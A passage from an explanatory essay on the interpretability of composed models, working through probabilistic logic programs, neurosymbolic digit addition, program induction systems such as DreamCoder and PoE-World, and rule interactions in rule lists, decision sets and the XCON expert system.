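| holds | holds | 1 | 0.18 × 0.24 = 0.0432 |
| holds | fails | 3 | 0.18 × 0.76 = 0.1368 |
| fails | holds | 3 | 0.82 × 0.24 = 0.1968 |
| fails | fails | 9 | 0.82 × 0.76 = 0.6232 |

The grass is wet in the first three rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.3768. The sum of 0.42 is too high because it counts the first row, where both proofs hold, twice. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) calls this the disjoint-sum problem, which gets harder as the number of proofs grows. In this example the proofs share no coins, so both fail with probability 0.82 × 0.76, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.3768 directly. ProbLog's online tutorial *Tossing coins* calls this a "noisy-or" effect.

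The usual remedy is to make the proofs exclude each other. *A Probabilistic Logic Programming Event Calculus* (2012) explains that this means adding negated conditions to each proof until it leaves out the worlds already counted, and *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) still describes essentially the same procedure. For the lawn, the two proofs become three cases:

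- The rain comes and gets through: 0.18.
- The sprinkler wets the grass and there is no rain: 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192.
- The sprinkler wets the grass, and there is rain that does not get through: 0.24 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0048.

These do add up to 0.3768, but the two sprinkler cases now mention rain, which the sprinkler rule does not. The division is also arbitrary, because the program does not determine how much of the answer is due to each rule. Counting rain first, as here, attributes 0.18 of the total to rain and 0.1968 to the sprinkler. Counting the sprinkler first attributes 0.24 to the sprinkler and only 0.1368 to rain.

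The 0.9 in the third line still has a clear meaning as the probability that rain, if it comes, wets the grass without help. The probability that the grass is wet given rain is slightly higher, 0.924, because the sprinkler sometimes wets the grass when the rain does not. Adding another cause, such as a leaking hose, takes one new line and leaves the old ones unchanged. The new line can only raise the 0.924, because rules in a program like this one can only add proofs. So 0.9 is a lower limit on the probability of wet grass given rain, before any other evidence comes in. The corresponding table in the Bayesian network would double in size, because it needs an entry for every combination of causes. The program needs only one number per cause because it assumes that each cause succeeds or fails independently of the others.

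### Weighted model counting

ProbLog does not have to list worlds one at a time. *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas* (2013) translates the program and the query into a single logical formula. For the wet lawn, it is

(rain AND rain gets through) OR (sprinkler AND sprinkler reaches the grass).

In logic, a "model" of a formula is an assignment of true and false to its variables that makes the formula true, and *model counting* means finding out how many there are. This formula has seven, one for each world in which the grass is wet. *Weighted model counting* adds up their weights instead:

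WMC(F) = Σ Π w(l).

The sum runs over all models of F, and the product over the literals *l* in each model. A literal is a variable or its negation. Here w(rain) is 0.2 and w(not rain) is 0.8, and the count is again 0.3768.

Conditioning on evidence takes only a second count. Dividing the weighted count of "wet AND rain" by that of "wet" gives a probability of 0.49 for rain given wet grass, the same as the network gave. Dierckx shows that Bayesian networks and networks of power lines that may fail can be translated in a similar way, so one counting program can handle many kinds of model. Markov logic also reduces to sums over worlds, but its weights apply to whole formulas and are not probabilities. Counting takes a lot of computation for large formulas, so much of the work on these systems aims to avoid the full sum.

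### Neurosymbolic predictors

Someone has to supply the numbers in a ProbLog program. DeepProbLog, an extension from 2018, lets a neural network supply them afresh for each input. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe the general design, which splits the model at its concepts, much as Barbiero and colleagues suggest. A *concept extractor*, usually a neural network, gives p(c | x), the probability of each combination c of concept values for the input x. An *inference layer* then applies the knowledge K, a logical formula written by people. The probability of a label y is

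p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over all c that entail y under K.

This is a weighted model count in which the network sets the weights. If K forbids some combinations of concepts, the model divides by the total weight of the allowed ones so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

The standard test task is adding two handwritten digits. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a well-known collection of such digits, and the label is their sum. The training data give the sum for each pair but never the digits themselves. K states that the sum equals the first digit plus the second. Dierckx writes the task as a ProbLog program with these probabilities for the two images:

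| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Second image | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Each row describes a ten-sided die instead of a coin, since an image shows exactly one digit. Three pairs of digits add up to 2, and they exclude each other, so here we can simply add:

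P(sum = 2) = 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.30 × 0.13 = 0.015 + 0.003 + 0.039 = 0.057.

If the correct sum is 2, training adjusts the network to raise the probability of that sum above 0.057. The pair (2, 0) accounts for 68% of that probability, (0, 2) for 26% and (1, 1) for 5%, and these shares determine how the network changes. It mostly learns to classify the first image as a 2 and the second as a 0. Marra and colleagues describe a method called EM-NeSy that uses such shares directly as training targets. If the shares are exact, the result is the same as training the whole system from end to end, so the logic engine does not have to be differentiable, contrary to a common belief.

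After training, a user can look up how probable each digit is for each image, and can read K. Each is easy to understand on its own, provided that the network's "2" output corresponds to images of twos, which training on sums alone does not guarantee. Combining them can still give a surprising answer. In the table, the most probable first digit is 2 and the most probable second digit is 3, but the model answers 6. Although (2, 3) is the most probable single pair, the pairs that add up to 6 have a total probability of 0.0973, while those that add up to 5 have a total of 0.0972. A sensible explanation would show the user the most probable pair given the model's answer, which is (2, 4). Such reversals should be rare with a well-trained network, which gives one digit a probability near 1 for most images, and more likely when images are blurred.

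### Penalties and fuzzy logic

Some designs use the same knowledge less strictly. The *semantic loss* turns K into a penalty during training. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (DeepLog, 2025) builds this version of the addition task from a network with two outputs, one for the digits and one for the sum. The penalty is

−log Σ p(c | x), summed over all c that entail the correct label under K,

which is about 2.86 for the images above if the correct sum is 2. Training minimises an ordinary prediction error plus some multiple of this penalty. Marconato and colleagues report that if training succeeds perfectly, the semantic loss and the probabilistic predictor both yield concept extractors that comply with K. The difference appears afterwards, because a network trained with the semantic loss predicts the sum without consulting K. This makes it fast and saves memory, but nothing prevents it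 from seeing a 2 and a 0 and giving their sum as 3. Even if the penalty is exactly zero on the training data, it may not be zero on new images.

*Fuzzy logic* replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and computes AND and OR with arithmetic. Logic Tensor Networks use it to measure how well the network's outputs satisfy K, which can take less computation than summing over every combination of concepts. In one common version, "A OR B" has the value a + b − ab. If "red light" is true to degree 0.9, then "red light OR red light" has the value 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99, although repeating a condition adds nothing. In probabilistic logic, the value stays at 0.9. Marconato and colleagues mention the general weakness that two logically equivalent ways of writing K can lead to different training. They add that, for some problems, the best fuzzy score does not correspond to any assignment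 of true and false that satisfies K.

*Abductive learning* works backwards from the label. For the images above, the network's best guess is (2, 3). If the correct sum is 2, the method finds the closest pair that adds up to 2 and trains the network on that pair as if it were the truth. If closeness means changing as few digits as possible, the pair is (2, 0).

When the network is certain of both digits, all these designs can give the same sum. When it is uncertain, they can differ:

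| Design | Use of K when predicting | Answer for the two images | Can the answer violate K? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic predictor | sums over all pairs of digits | 6 | no |
| Abductive learning | adds the most probable digits | 5 | no |
| Logic Tensor Network | adds the most probable digits, using fuzzy truth | 5 | yes, if the most probable concepts already violate K |
| Semantic loss | none | whatever the network outputs for the sum | yes |

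The guarantee in the first two rows covers only the step from concepts to label. If a predictor misclassifies a 7 as a 1, it still adds correctly but gets the wrong sum.

### Predictors in 2025 and 2026

The number of terms in the sum over concepts grows quickly with the number of digits. Two numbers with two digits each have 10,000 combinations of digits, and two numbers with four digits each have 100 million. The amount of computation also depends partly on how people write K. The DeepLog experiments compare two versions for numbers with two digits. One treats the whole sum as a single quantity and calculates a probability for each of its 199 possible values. The other adds column by column, carrying digits, and needs only 22 probabilities. Both encode the same arithmetic, but a person could more easily follow the second version on paper.

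Other systems search more selectively. *DPNL* (2026) fixes one concept at a time and checks whether the answer is already settled. If the target sum is 2 and the first digit is 7, no second digit can produce that sum, so the search skips ten pairs at once. A variant stops early and returns bounds guaranteed to contain the exact probability. *DeepProofLog* (2025) treats building a proof as a series of decisions and learns which step to take next. On digit addition, one version matched the accuracy of exact systems and trained considerably faster.

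Marra and colleagues also describe A-NeSI, which trains additional neural networks to approximate the inference. They warn that the quality of such approximations has to be checked for each task. Because of the approximation, a reader who correctly redoes the sum from the concept probabilities and K may get a different answer from the system's.

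## Programs learned by probabilistic inference

In the digit-addition systems, people wrote the program, and training only adjusted the probabilities that went into it. Other systems learn the program itself by searching a large space of possible programs for one that accounts for the examples, so training produces code that people can read.

### A prior over programs

*Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023) plainly describes the scheme that most of these systems share. A designer chooses a language of basic parts and ways to join them. A prior gives every program in the language a probability, usually favouring short programs. The likelihood is the probability that a given program would produce the examples. As with Bayesian rule lists, a search then looks for programs with a high posterior probability.

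In a tiny language for functions of a number x, an expression might be x with probability 0.4, the number 2 with probability 0.2, a sum of two expressions with probability 0.2, or a product of two expressions with probability 0.2. The program x + x then has a prior probability of 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032. Adding a third x multiplies this by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so programs quickly become less probable as they get longer.

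Suppose the only example turns 2 into 4. A program that gets this right has a likelihood of 1, and any other has a likelihood of 0. Eight programs remain:

| Function | Programs | Total prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| doubling | x + x, 2 × x, x × 2 | 0.064 | 44% |
| squaring | x × x | 0.032 | 22% |
| adding 2 | x + 2, 2 + x | 0.032 | 22% |
| always 4 | 2 + 2, 2 × 2 | 0.016 | 11% |

A second example that turns 3 into 9 leaves only x × x.

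A person can list all the candidates here, but in a realistic language their number grows exponentially with the length of the program. Ellis, Wong and colleagues write in *DreamCoder* (2020) that the search has almost always been intractable for general-purpose algorithms, so researchers designed both the language and the search by hand for one kind of problem. A recent survey, *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), notes that focusing on a specific class of concepts makes the models more tractable.

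### Drawing programs for handwritten characters

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) applied the scheme to handwriting. Its model, Bayesian program learning, represents a character as a short program for drawing it. A *stroke* begins when the pen touches the paper and ends when it lifts. *Sub-strokes* are simpler movements within a stroke, separated by brief pauses. A *relation* specifies whether a stroke starts at the beginning of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of it. A capital T could be a horizontal stroke followed by a vertical one that starts along the first. Each run of the program adds some noise to the movements and may stretch or tilt the whole character, so each T comes out slightly different.

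The model learned its prior from recordings of people's pen movements and images of 964 characters in 30 other alphabets. The prior captures how many strokes a character tends to have and which movements tend to follow each other. Given one image of an unfamiliar character, the model quickly proposes several ways to split the lines into strokes and then refines the most promising ones. For one character in the paper, the two best programs have log-probabilities of −505 and −593. If these are natural logarithms, the first program is about 10³⁸ times as probable as the second, so a reader can ignore the alternatives.

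In the main test, people and models saw one image of a new character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing has an error rate of 95%. The error rate was 4.5% for people, 3.3% for Bayesian program learning, and 8.0% for the best neural network in the comparison. A version of Bayesian program learning that could use only one stroke per character had an error rate of 14.0%.

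Lake and colleagues also asked judges to tell nine drawings by people apart from nine by the model. The judges were right 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance. When people and the model had invented new characters in the style of a foreign alphabet, judges were right 49% of the time.

Neural networks soon did better on some versions of the task. The progress report *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) lists a network with a 1.5% error rate, though it had trained on distorted images and on four times as many characters, most of them rotated copies. Lake and colleagues retrained another leading network on the original 964 characters, and its error rate was 13.7%. With only five alphabets to learn from, that network's error rate was about 30% and Bayesian program learning's was about 4%. These comparisons are from 2018 or earlier and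 don't show how current networks would do.

A single stroke in such a program is easy to read, since anyone can draw it. Predicting from the program which images the model will match to the same character is harder. To compare images, the model refits the program to each one and scores the result. In one example, the matching image scores −646 and two others score −1276 and −1794. The score depends on all the strokes and relations together, and on how much variation the model has learned to allow. The description "horizontal stroke, then vertical stroke" doesn't show how far a T can lean before the model classifies it as another letter.

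The judges compared drawings and never saw the programs, so their verdicts are evidence that the output looks human but little evidence that the programs are readable. One version of the test came closer to testing readability, because the judges watched films of the characters being drawn and could see the order and direction of the strokes. They identified the machine 59% of the time. The programs also don't explicitly represent some structure that people notice at once, such as symmetry and parallel lines.

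### Time series described in sentences

The Automatic Statistician learns a formula for a time series and then translates it into English. Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*, built it on Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. The *kernel* of a Gaussian process specifies how strongly the curve's values at any two times are correlated, and so what kind of curve to expect. The system has five basic kernels, for constant, linear, smooth and periodic curves and for noise. It can add kernels, multiply them, or switch from one to another at some date.

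The search starts with noise alone, tries small changes to the formula, keeps the best result and repeats. Its score rewards a good fit to the data and penalises every extra parameter. The system then multiplies out the brackets, so the formula becomes a sum of products. A sum of kernels corresponds to a sum of independent curves, so the system can describe each product in its own sentence. One kernel in the product supplies the noun and the others supply modifiers. For instance, "periodic × linear" becomes a periodic function with linearly varying amplitude.

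For the monthly number of international airline passengers, the system found four components:

| Kernel | Description, slightly reworded | Variation explained so far | Average error so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | a linear increase | 85.4% | 34.03 |
| smooth × periodic × linear | a roughly yearly cycle whose swings grow linearly | 98.5% | 12.44 |
| smooth | a smooth function | 99.8% | 9.10 |
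| noise × linear | noise that grows linearly | 100.0% | 9.10 |

The average error, measured on data held out from fitting, is 280.30 with no components. Adding the last component does not reduce this error, and the automatic report includes a warning that such components may be noise or artefacts. In four centuries of data on solar activity, the system found a cycle of 10.8 years and a flat stretch from 1643 to 1716, which closely matches the Maunder minimum of 1645 to 1715, when sunspots were extremely rare.

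This example supports the view that readable parts make a readable whole, since a reader can get the forecast by adding four curves, each described by a sentence. But the data constrain only the sum. Suppose the trend and the yearly cycle could each include a constant. The trend could then be 50 passengers higher and the cycle 50 lower without changing the total, so both components would look very uncertain even if the total were well known. Lloyd and colleagues found this problem in an earlier model of the airline data. To solve it, they had to consider how the parts would combine, and they defined the linear and periodic kernels without constants.

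Multiplying out can also produce too many sentences. A product of three sums with three terms each becomes 27 components, unless some simplify. Lloyd and colleagues therefore tried a second version of the search that penalises formulas with many components. Across 13 time series, this version extrapolated less accurately than the unrestricted one, although both did better than the other methods they tested. They chose the wording of the descriptions by their own judgement and report no test with readers.

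Later systems keep many formulas at once. *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (2019) returns an ensemble of programs because an ensemble models the data more accurately than a single program. *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (Saad, Patton and colleagues, 2023) puts a prior on kernel formulas and maintains a weighted collection of them, which it updates as new data arrive. Its point forecasts for 1,428 monthly economic series were over 14% more accurate than those of nine statistical and neural methods.

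As with Letham's averaged rule lists, the forecast now comes from the whole collection. Suppose the trend is 200 passengers. Each December, one formula, with a weight of 0.6, adds 20 to the trend, and another, with a weight of 0.4, multiplies it by 1.2. They predict 220 and 240, and the collection predicts 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 240 = 228, which neither formula gives. However, users can still find the total weight of all formulas with a given feature. Both of these formulas contain a yearly cycle, so the probability of a yearly cycle is 100%, even though its form is uncertain.

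### Libraries of learned functions

DreamCoder, the system by Ellis and colleagues, extends its own programming language as it learns, so that programs that were long can become short. It works in cycles of three phases. In the first, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, each typically specified by a few examples. In the second, it looks for fragments that recur in the solutions and adds them to a library as new functions. In the third, it trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task will need, partly on random problems generated from the library. The network only guides the search, so a solution still has to fit the examples, and a person can read the solution without understanding the network.

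The second phase is a form of compression. If a fragment of ten symbols occurs in six programs, it takes up 60 symbols. Defining it once as a function and calling it by a single symbol takes 16. Since shorter programs have a higher prior, such a function raises the joint probability of the library and the programs. Programs often do similar things in different ways, which can hide the fragment they have in common. DreamCoder therefore also considers equivalent ways to write each program, of which there were about 10¹⁴ in one small example. From one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number, it extracted "map", a function that applies any given operation to each item.

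For lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used that function to find the largest number, and used that in turn to find the nth largest. A sorting program written with these functions needs only five calls and takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The search found it in under ten minutes. Written in the original language, the same program needs 32 calls and is cryptic, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

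The library improved results in other domains too. DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition within ten minutes before learning, and 79.6% after. In another experiment, it started with arithmetic and basic list operations and learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, building functions for vector algebra along the way.

The learned functions have no names because the compression objective doesn't involve words. A new function is a fragment of code with gaps for its inputs, and people add labels like "filter" when they recognise what it does. Ellis and colleagues inspected the library from a drawing task and recognised routines for polygons, circles and spirals. People can recognise a fragment this way when it matches an idea they already have, but a fragment that joined half of one idea to half of another would also enter the library if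 it saved enough space. LILO, a 2023 system that *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) cites, adds documentation to the compressed code.

A deterministic function always gives the same output for the same inputs, so once a reader knows what it does, that knowledge holds wherever the function appears, as Premise 1 requires. But a short program can leave out details that are in the functions it calls. For example, the five-call program doesn't show how "nth largest" counts repeated numbers, which determines whether it sorts the list 3, 3, 1 correctly. To find out, the reader has to read that function and possibly the functions it calls.

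### PoE-World and its many small programs

Since 2024, much of this work has used large language models to write the programs. A common aim is to build a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next in an environment and lets a planner try out actions in advance. WorldCoder (2024) has a language model write one Python program for the whole environment and repair it when its predictions fail. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *PoE-World* that this did not work well beyond simple grid worlds. They instead learn hundreds of small programs, which they call experts, and combine them.

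Each expert encodes one regularity. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, one expert sets the player's horizontal velocity to −1 when the player does nothing on a conveyor belt. Another makes the player jump when someone presses the fire button while the player is on a platform. The language model, GPT-4o, receives a description of what changed between two moments, suggests causes in plain English, and turns each suggestion into Python. The code contains ordinary words such as "player" and "ladder" because an object detector supplies labelled objects. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair the detector by hand for each game.

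The system turns each expert into a probability distribution with a peak at the predicted value. The experts' distributions are then multiplied:

P(next state) ∝ Π pᵢ(next state)^θᵢ

Here pᵢ is the distribution of expert i, and θᵢ is its weight, which the system fits to the observed play. The sign ∝ means the products must be divided by their total so that they add up to 1. This shared division makes each expert's effect depend on the others. If an expert's condition does not hold, its distribution is flat and has no effect. The system deletes experts whose weight falls below 0.01.

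Suppose a second, invented expert predicts that a player who does nothing stays still. With invented probabilities, a player who does nothing on a conveyor belt might get these predictions:

| Horizontal velocity | Belt expert, weight 1 | Stay-still expert | Combined, if stay-still has weight 0.5 | Combined, if stay-still has weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
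| +1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Both experts are readable, but a reader cannot tell from their code whether the player will move, because that depends on the weights. The design limits how much a reader has to combine, since each expert affects only one attribute of one type of object. To predict the player's horizontal velocity, a reader can skip every expert about skulls or vertical movement. Adding an expert leaves the code of the others unchanged, although the system then fits all the weights again.

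Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave PoE-World a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames for each game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a planner using the learned model reached the first key in 5 of 9 attempts, and in 4 of 9 on a rearranged level with more enemies and ladders, for which it had no demonstration. WorldCoder with the same planner never reached the key, and neither did a standard reinforcement-learning method after 20 million steps. In *Pong*, which is played to 21 points, PoE-World lost by about 12 points and WorldCoder by 17, while the reinforcement-learning method won by 17 after 20 million steps.

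On random frames from *Montezuma's Revenge*, the model predicted 76% of the attributes of moving objects correctly but got the whole next state right only 31% of the time. Small errors in separate attributes add up, so a reader who checked one attribute at a time would overestimate how often the model gets the whole state right.

The model also has a few hard constraints, such as that a player's feet must line up with the top of a platform. A predicted state has to satisfy at least one of them. Removing them lowered the accuracy of single predictions only from 31% to 30%, but the number of successful attempts fell from 5 to 2. Someone who studied only single predictions would probably conclude that the constraints hardly matter. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that the constraints keep poor predictions usable over a long plan.

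The complete model for *Montezuma's Revenge* has more than 4,000 lines of code. At five seconds per line, reading it would take more than five hours, not counting any work on the weights. WorldCoder's program has fewer than 100 lines and is much easier to read, but it gets the game badly wrong. The player can fly around the map, and some versions include bullets that are not in the game. Piriyakulkij and colleagues write that a program-structured model exposes an interpretable interface to beliefs about the world, but they report no test of whether people can use the experts to predict the game.

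### World models as code in 2026

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) explains that such models are appealing because the language model only writes the code and an ordinary computer runs it, so people can test the program and reproduce its results exactly. According to the survey, each program covers just one environment. *Code World Model* (2026) reviews several such systems, including one that encodes a game's moves, observations and rewards as functions for a planner to use.

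The predictions can be exact when there are few rules. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a language model wrote programs that had to pass verification before use. The programs matched their environments bit for bit, and planning with them worked as well as planning with the true rules. But the method failed once a single program had to cover more than about eight interacting rules. The language model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so a stronger one might handle more rules.

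The paper proposes composing larger programs from parts as a next step. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion with Atari games, where they consider learning a single program for everything intractable. Splitting a world into small programs makes it easier to learn, but the reader then has more parts to combine.

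## Interactions between definite rules

The argument that readable parts make a readable whole assumes that each part has a meaning independent of the others. This assumption can fail even for rules that hold with certainty, because a rule's effect often depends on whether another rule has applied first.

### Hidden negations in rule lists

A rule in an if / else-if list applies only when every rule above it has failed. Suppose a bank uses this invented list:

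```
IF       income over 50,000            grant
ELSE IF  earlier default               refuse
ELSE IF  over 2 years in the same job  grant
ELSE                                   refuse
```

Written out in full, its four lines are:

| Line | Full condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income over 50,000 | grant |
| 2 | earlier default AND NOT income over 50,000 | refuse |
| 3 | over 2 years in the same job AND NOT earlier default AND NOT income over 50,000 | grant |
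| 4 | NOT over 2 years in the same job AND NOT earlier default AND NOT income over 50,000 | refuse |

An applicant with a default and an income of 60,000 gets the loan, though someone who read only the second line of the list would conclude that the bank refuses everyone who has ever defaulted. Each rule applies only when none of the rules above it does, so rule 7 in a longer list contains six hidden negations.

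Deleting a rule therefore lets the rules below it cover more cases, even though their wording stays the same. If the bank drops line 1, the high earners pass on to lines 2 to 4. The bank then refuses those with a default, grants loans to those with a steady job and no default, and refuses the rest.

The negations get more complicated when the earlier rules have several conditions each. A case doesn't match the rule "A AND B" if either A or B is false. If six rules have two conditions each, all different, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations of one false condition per rule, and any one of them is enough to ensure that no rule matches. "None of the above" covers all 64, but a reader has to go back through the six rules to find out whether it applies to some group of people.

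The order of rules does not always matter. In the arrest list from Broward County, all three rules predict an arrest, so reordering them would not change any prediction. One of the negations implicit in the third rule is also redundant, since a person with more than three prior offences cannot have two or three. In the stroke list, however, each line has its own risk, so swapping two lines can change the estimate for any patient who matches both.

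The rules in a rule list can't be interpreted independently, but each depends only on the rules above it, which a person reading from the top has already seen. This is manageable in a list of six or seven rules. But the last rule in a list of 700 applies only if none of the previous 699 do, and hardly anyone could keep track of them all.

### Decision sets

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, removed the order. A *decision set* is a collection of separate if-then rules, plus a default for cases that match none of them. For the bank, it might be:

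```
IF  income over 50,000            grant
IF  earlier default               refuse
IF  over 2 years in the same job  grant
Otherwise                         refuse
```

The applicant with a default and an income of 60,000 now matches two rules that disagree. Lakkaraju and colleagues resolve such conflicts by using the matching rule with the best F1 score on the training data. This score combines how often a rule is right with how many of the relevant cases it catches. If the income rule scores higher, the applicant gets the loan, and the rule about defaults again has a hidden exception. The exception is harder to find than in a list because the reader needs to know the scores. It can also reverse if the bank recalculates the scores on new data, even though the text of the rules stays the same.

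Lakkaraju and colleagues try to make such conflicts rare. Their learning method favours accurate, short and few rules, and penalises overlap between them. Two rules can never apply to the same case if they contain contradictory conditions, such as "over 60" and "60 or under". Ruling out overlap completely requires such a contradiction in every pair of rules, which means 15 pairs for six rules and 1,225 for 50. For the bank, the simplest way is to add "income of 50,000 or less", a condition the list left implicit, to the rule about defaults.

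That makes the rule longer, but a person can read it without the others. In a user study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people answered questions about decision sets faster and more accurately than questions about ordered lists. However, the penalty on overlap counts only cases in the training data, so two rules that never apply to the same training case may still both apply to a new one.

### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

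Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, let customers choose each component of a computer. Most of the systems it sold were therefore one of a kind, and someone had to check that each order would work. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a rule-based program for this job and called it R1, though it was known inside Digital as XCON.

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program that configures orders for one range of machines, the VAX-11/780. The program takes a customer's order, adds any missing components, and draws diagrams that show the technician where everything goes. Digital supported about 420 components, each with about eight properties that a person configuring them needed to know. Many of the constraints have exceptions. For example, a nine-slot backplane (a board with slots for circuit modules) can usually replace two four-slot ones, but not the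 second and third in a box, because those two draw on different power regulators.

R1 keeps facts about the order and the unfinished configuration in a *working memory*. On each cycle, it finds every rule whose conditions match those facts, chooses one and carries out its action. The action changes the working memory, so other rules may match on the next cycle. Several rules match on almost every cycle, and McDermott writes that it often makes no difference which one R1 chooses. When it does matter, R1 relies heavily on the *special-case strategy*. If one match uses all the facts that a second match uses and some more, R1 chooses the first, on the assumption that it fits the situation better.

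Suppose one rule places a module in any free slot. A second rule has the same conditions plus one more, that the module is a multiplexer, and starts a check for panel space in the cabinet. R1 selects the second rule whenever both match, so the first has an unwritten exception for multiplexers. A programmer can create this exception by adding the second rule anywhere in the program, without looking at the first. In an ordered list, a rule's position shows which one goes first, but in R1 a reader has to compare their conditions.

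In *The Formative Years*, McDermott translates a real rule much like the second one into English. It has eight conditions, including that R1 is currently placing modules, that it has selected the next module to try, and that the electrical load on the backplane is known. Other rules have to establish these facts first. McDermott grouped the rules by subtask so that each could leave part of the situation out of its conditions, which kept the rules shorter. But a reader who wants to know when the rule will apply has to find out which other rules establish the facts it requires.

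The R1 prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. By September, it had about 750. McDermott noticed that R1 had needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. That autumn, six experts checked its work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital's manufacturing plants began to use it regularly in January 1980. McDermott concluded that refining and extending such a system was "quite easy".

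### Why changes to XCON became hard to predict

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that after seven years XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about a dozen rules every working day. They call XCON's performance satisfactory but write that it was becoming increasingly difficult to change. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) call its maintenance a nightmare in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*.

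The growth in the number of rules explains part of this. With 750 rules, about 281,000 pairs could in principle compete, and with 6,200 rules the number rises to about 19 million. The rules in most of these pairs never match at the same time, but a programmer who changes a rule needs to know which ones do.

It can be hard to predict how even two rules will interact. Yen and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook problem in which a monkey has to get bananas that hang from the ceiling. Under one rule, the monkey fetches a ladder if the object it wants is on the ceiling. A programmer then adds a rule that makes the monkey give up if the object is fixed to the ceiling, as a fan is. A person can see that the new rule is a special case of the first. But according to Yen and colleagues, OPS5, a later version of the language in which McDermott wrote R1, measures how specific a rule is by counting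 its condition elements. Each rule has two, one for the goal and one for the object, and "fixed" only adds a detail to the second. The new rule therefore does not count as more specific, and the programmer cannot easily tell whether the monkey will give up or fetch a ladder.

Rules can also interact through the timing of facts. The language OPS5 favours rules that involve the facts most recently added to working memory, according to the University of Texas lecture page *Conflict Resolution*. A programmer can therefore change which of two rules takes precedence by editing a third rule that supplies one of the facts a little earlier or later.

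Some of XCON's exceptions were written into the rules. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland translate a rule for mounting equipment in containers, which requires that the computer is not one of five named models. Readers can see this exception, but it can still go wrong when products change. If Digital brings out a sixth model, the rule applies to it unless someone adds the model to the list.

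Yen and colleagues proposed a different design, in which the computer uses the meaning of the conditions to work out which piece of knowledge is more specific. It would recognise that "fixed to the ceiling" is a special case of "on the ceiling", and the programmer could check this before running the program. Their example had only 2 rules and 14 of the procedures that these rules call. They left tests on medium and large systems to future work.

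### The RIME rewrite and the 1987 assessment

Digital decided to rewrite XCON in a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit". Van de Brug, Bachant and McDermott described the approach in *The Taming of R1* (1986). In the old program, rules often controlled the order of work indirectly, by leaving facts in working memory that triggered other rules. In RIME, a programmer has to assign each rule to a subtask and to one step of a fixed procedure. The steps include proposing possible actions, discarding unsuitable ones, choosing one and carrying it out. The programmer then has to compare a rule for discarding actions only with other rules at the same step of the same subtask.

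This can save a lot of checking. If the 6,200 rules fell into 100 hypothetical groups of 62, and only rules in the same group could compete, there would be 189,100 pairs to consider instead of 19 million. The groups would not be completely separate, since a rule in one can change facts that rules in another depend on.

Soloway and colleagues assessed the new system while Digital was still writing it, so they could only forecast whether it would be easier to maintain than the old one. They had no data on how long changes took after the switch or how many caused errors. Maintainability also differs somewhat from readability. With good tests, a programmer can change a program safely without understanding all of it, although people who cannot predict the effect of a change clearly lack some understanding of the program.

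Interactions between rules were only one cause of XCON's troubles. Digital kept introducing new products, and even independent rules about them would have needed updating. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues blame the high cost on the rate of change together with the number of rules. They add that the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so Digital split the rules into modules that different people could specialise in.

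Their own system, PROSE, provides a rough comparison. It configured telephone equipment for AT&T, some of which changed almost as fast as Digital's products. PROSE stores its knowledge mainly as descriptions of valid configurations. For example, two kinds of circuit pack share seven slots on one type of shelf, so the shelf can hold at most seven of these packs in total. A constraint like this means the same thing whatever other constraints the system contains. Adding another can exclude more configurations, but it cannot allow an eighth pack.

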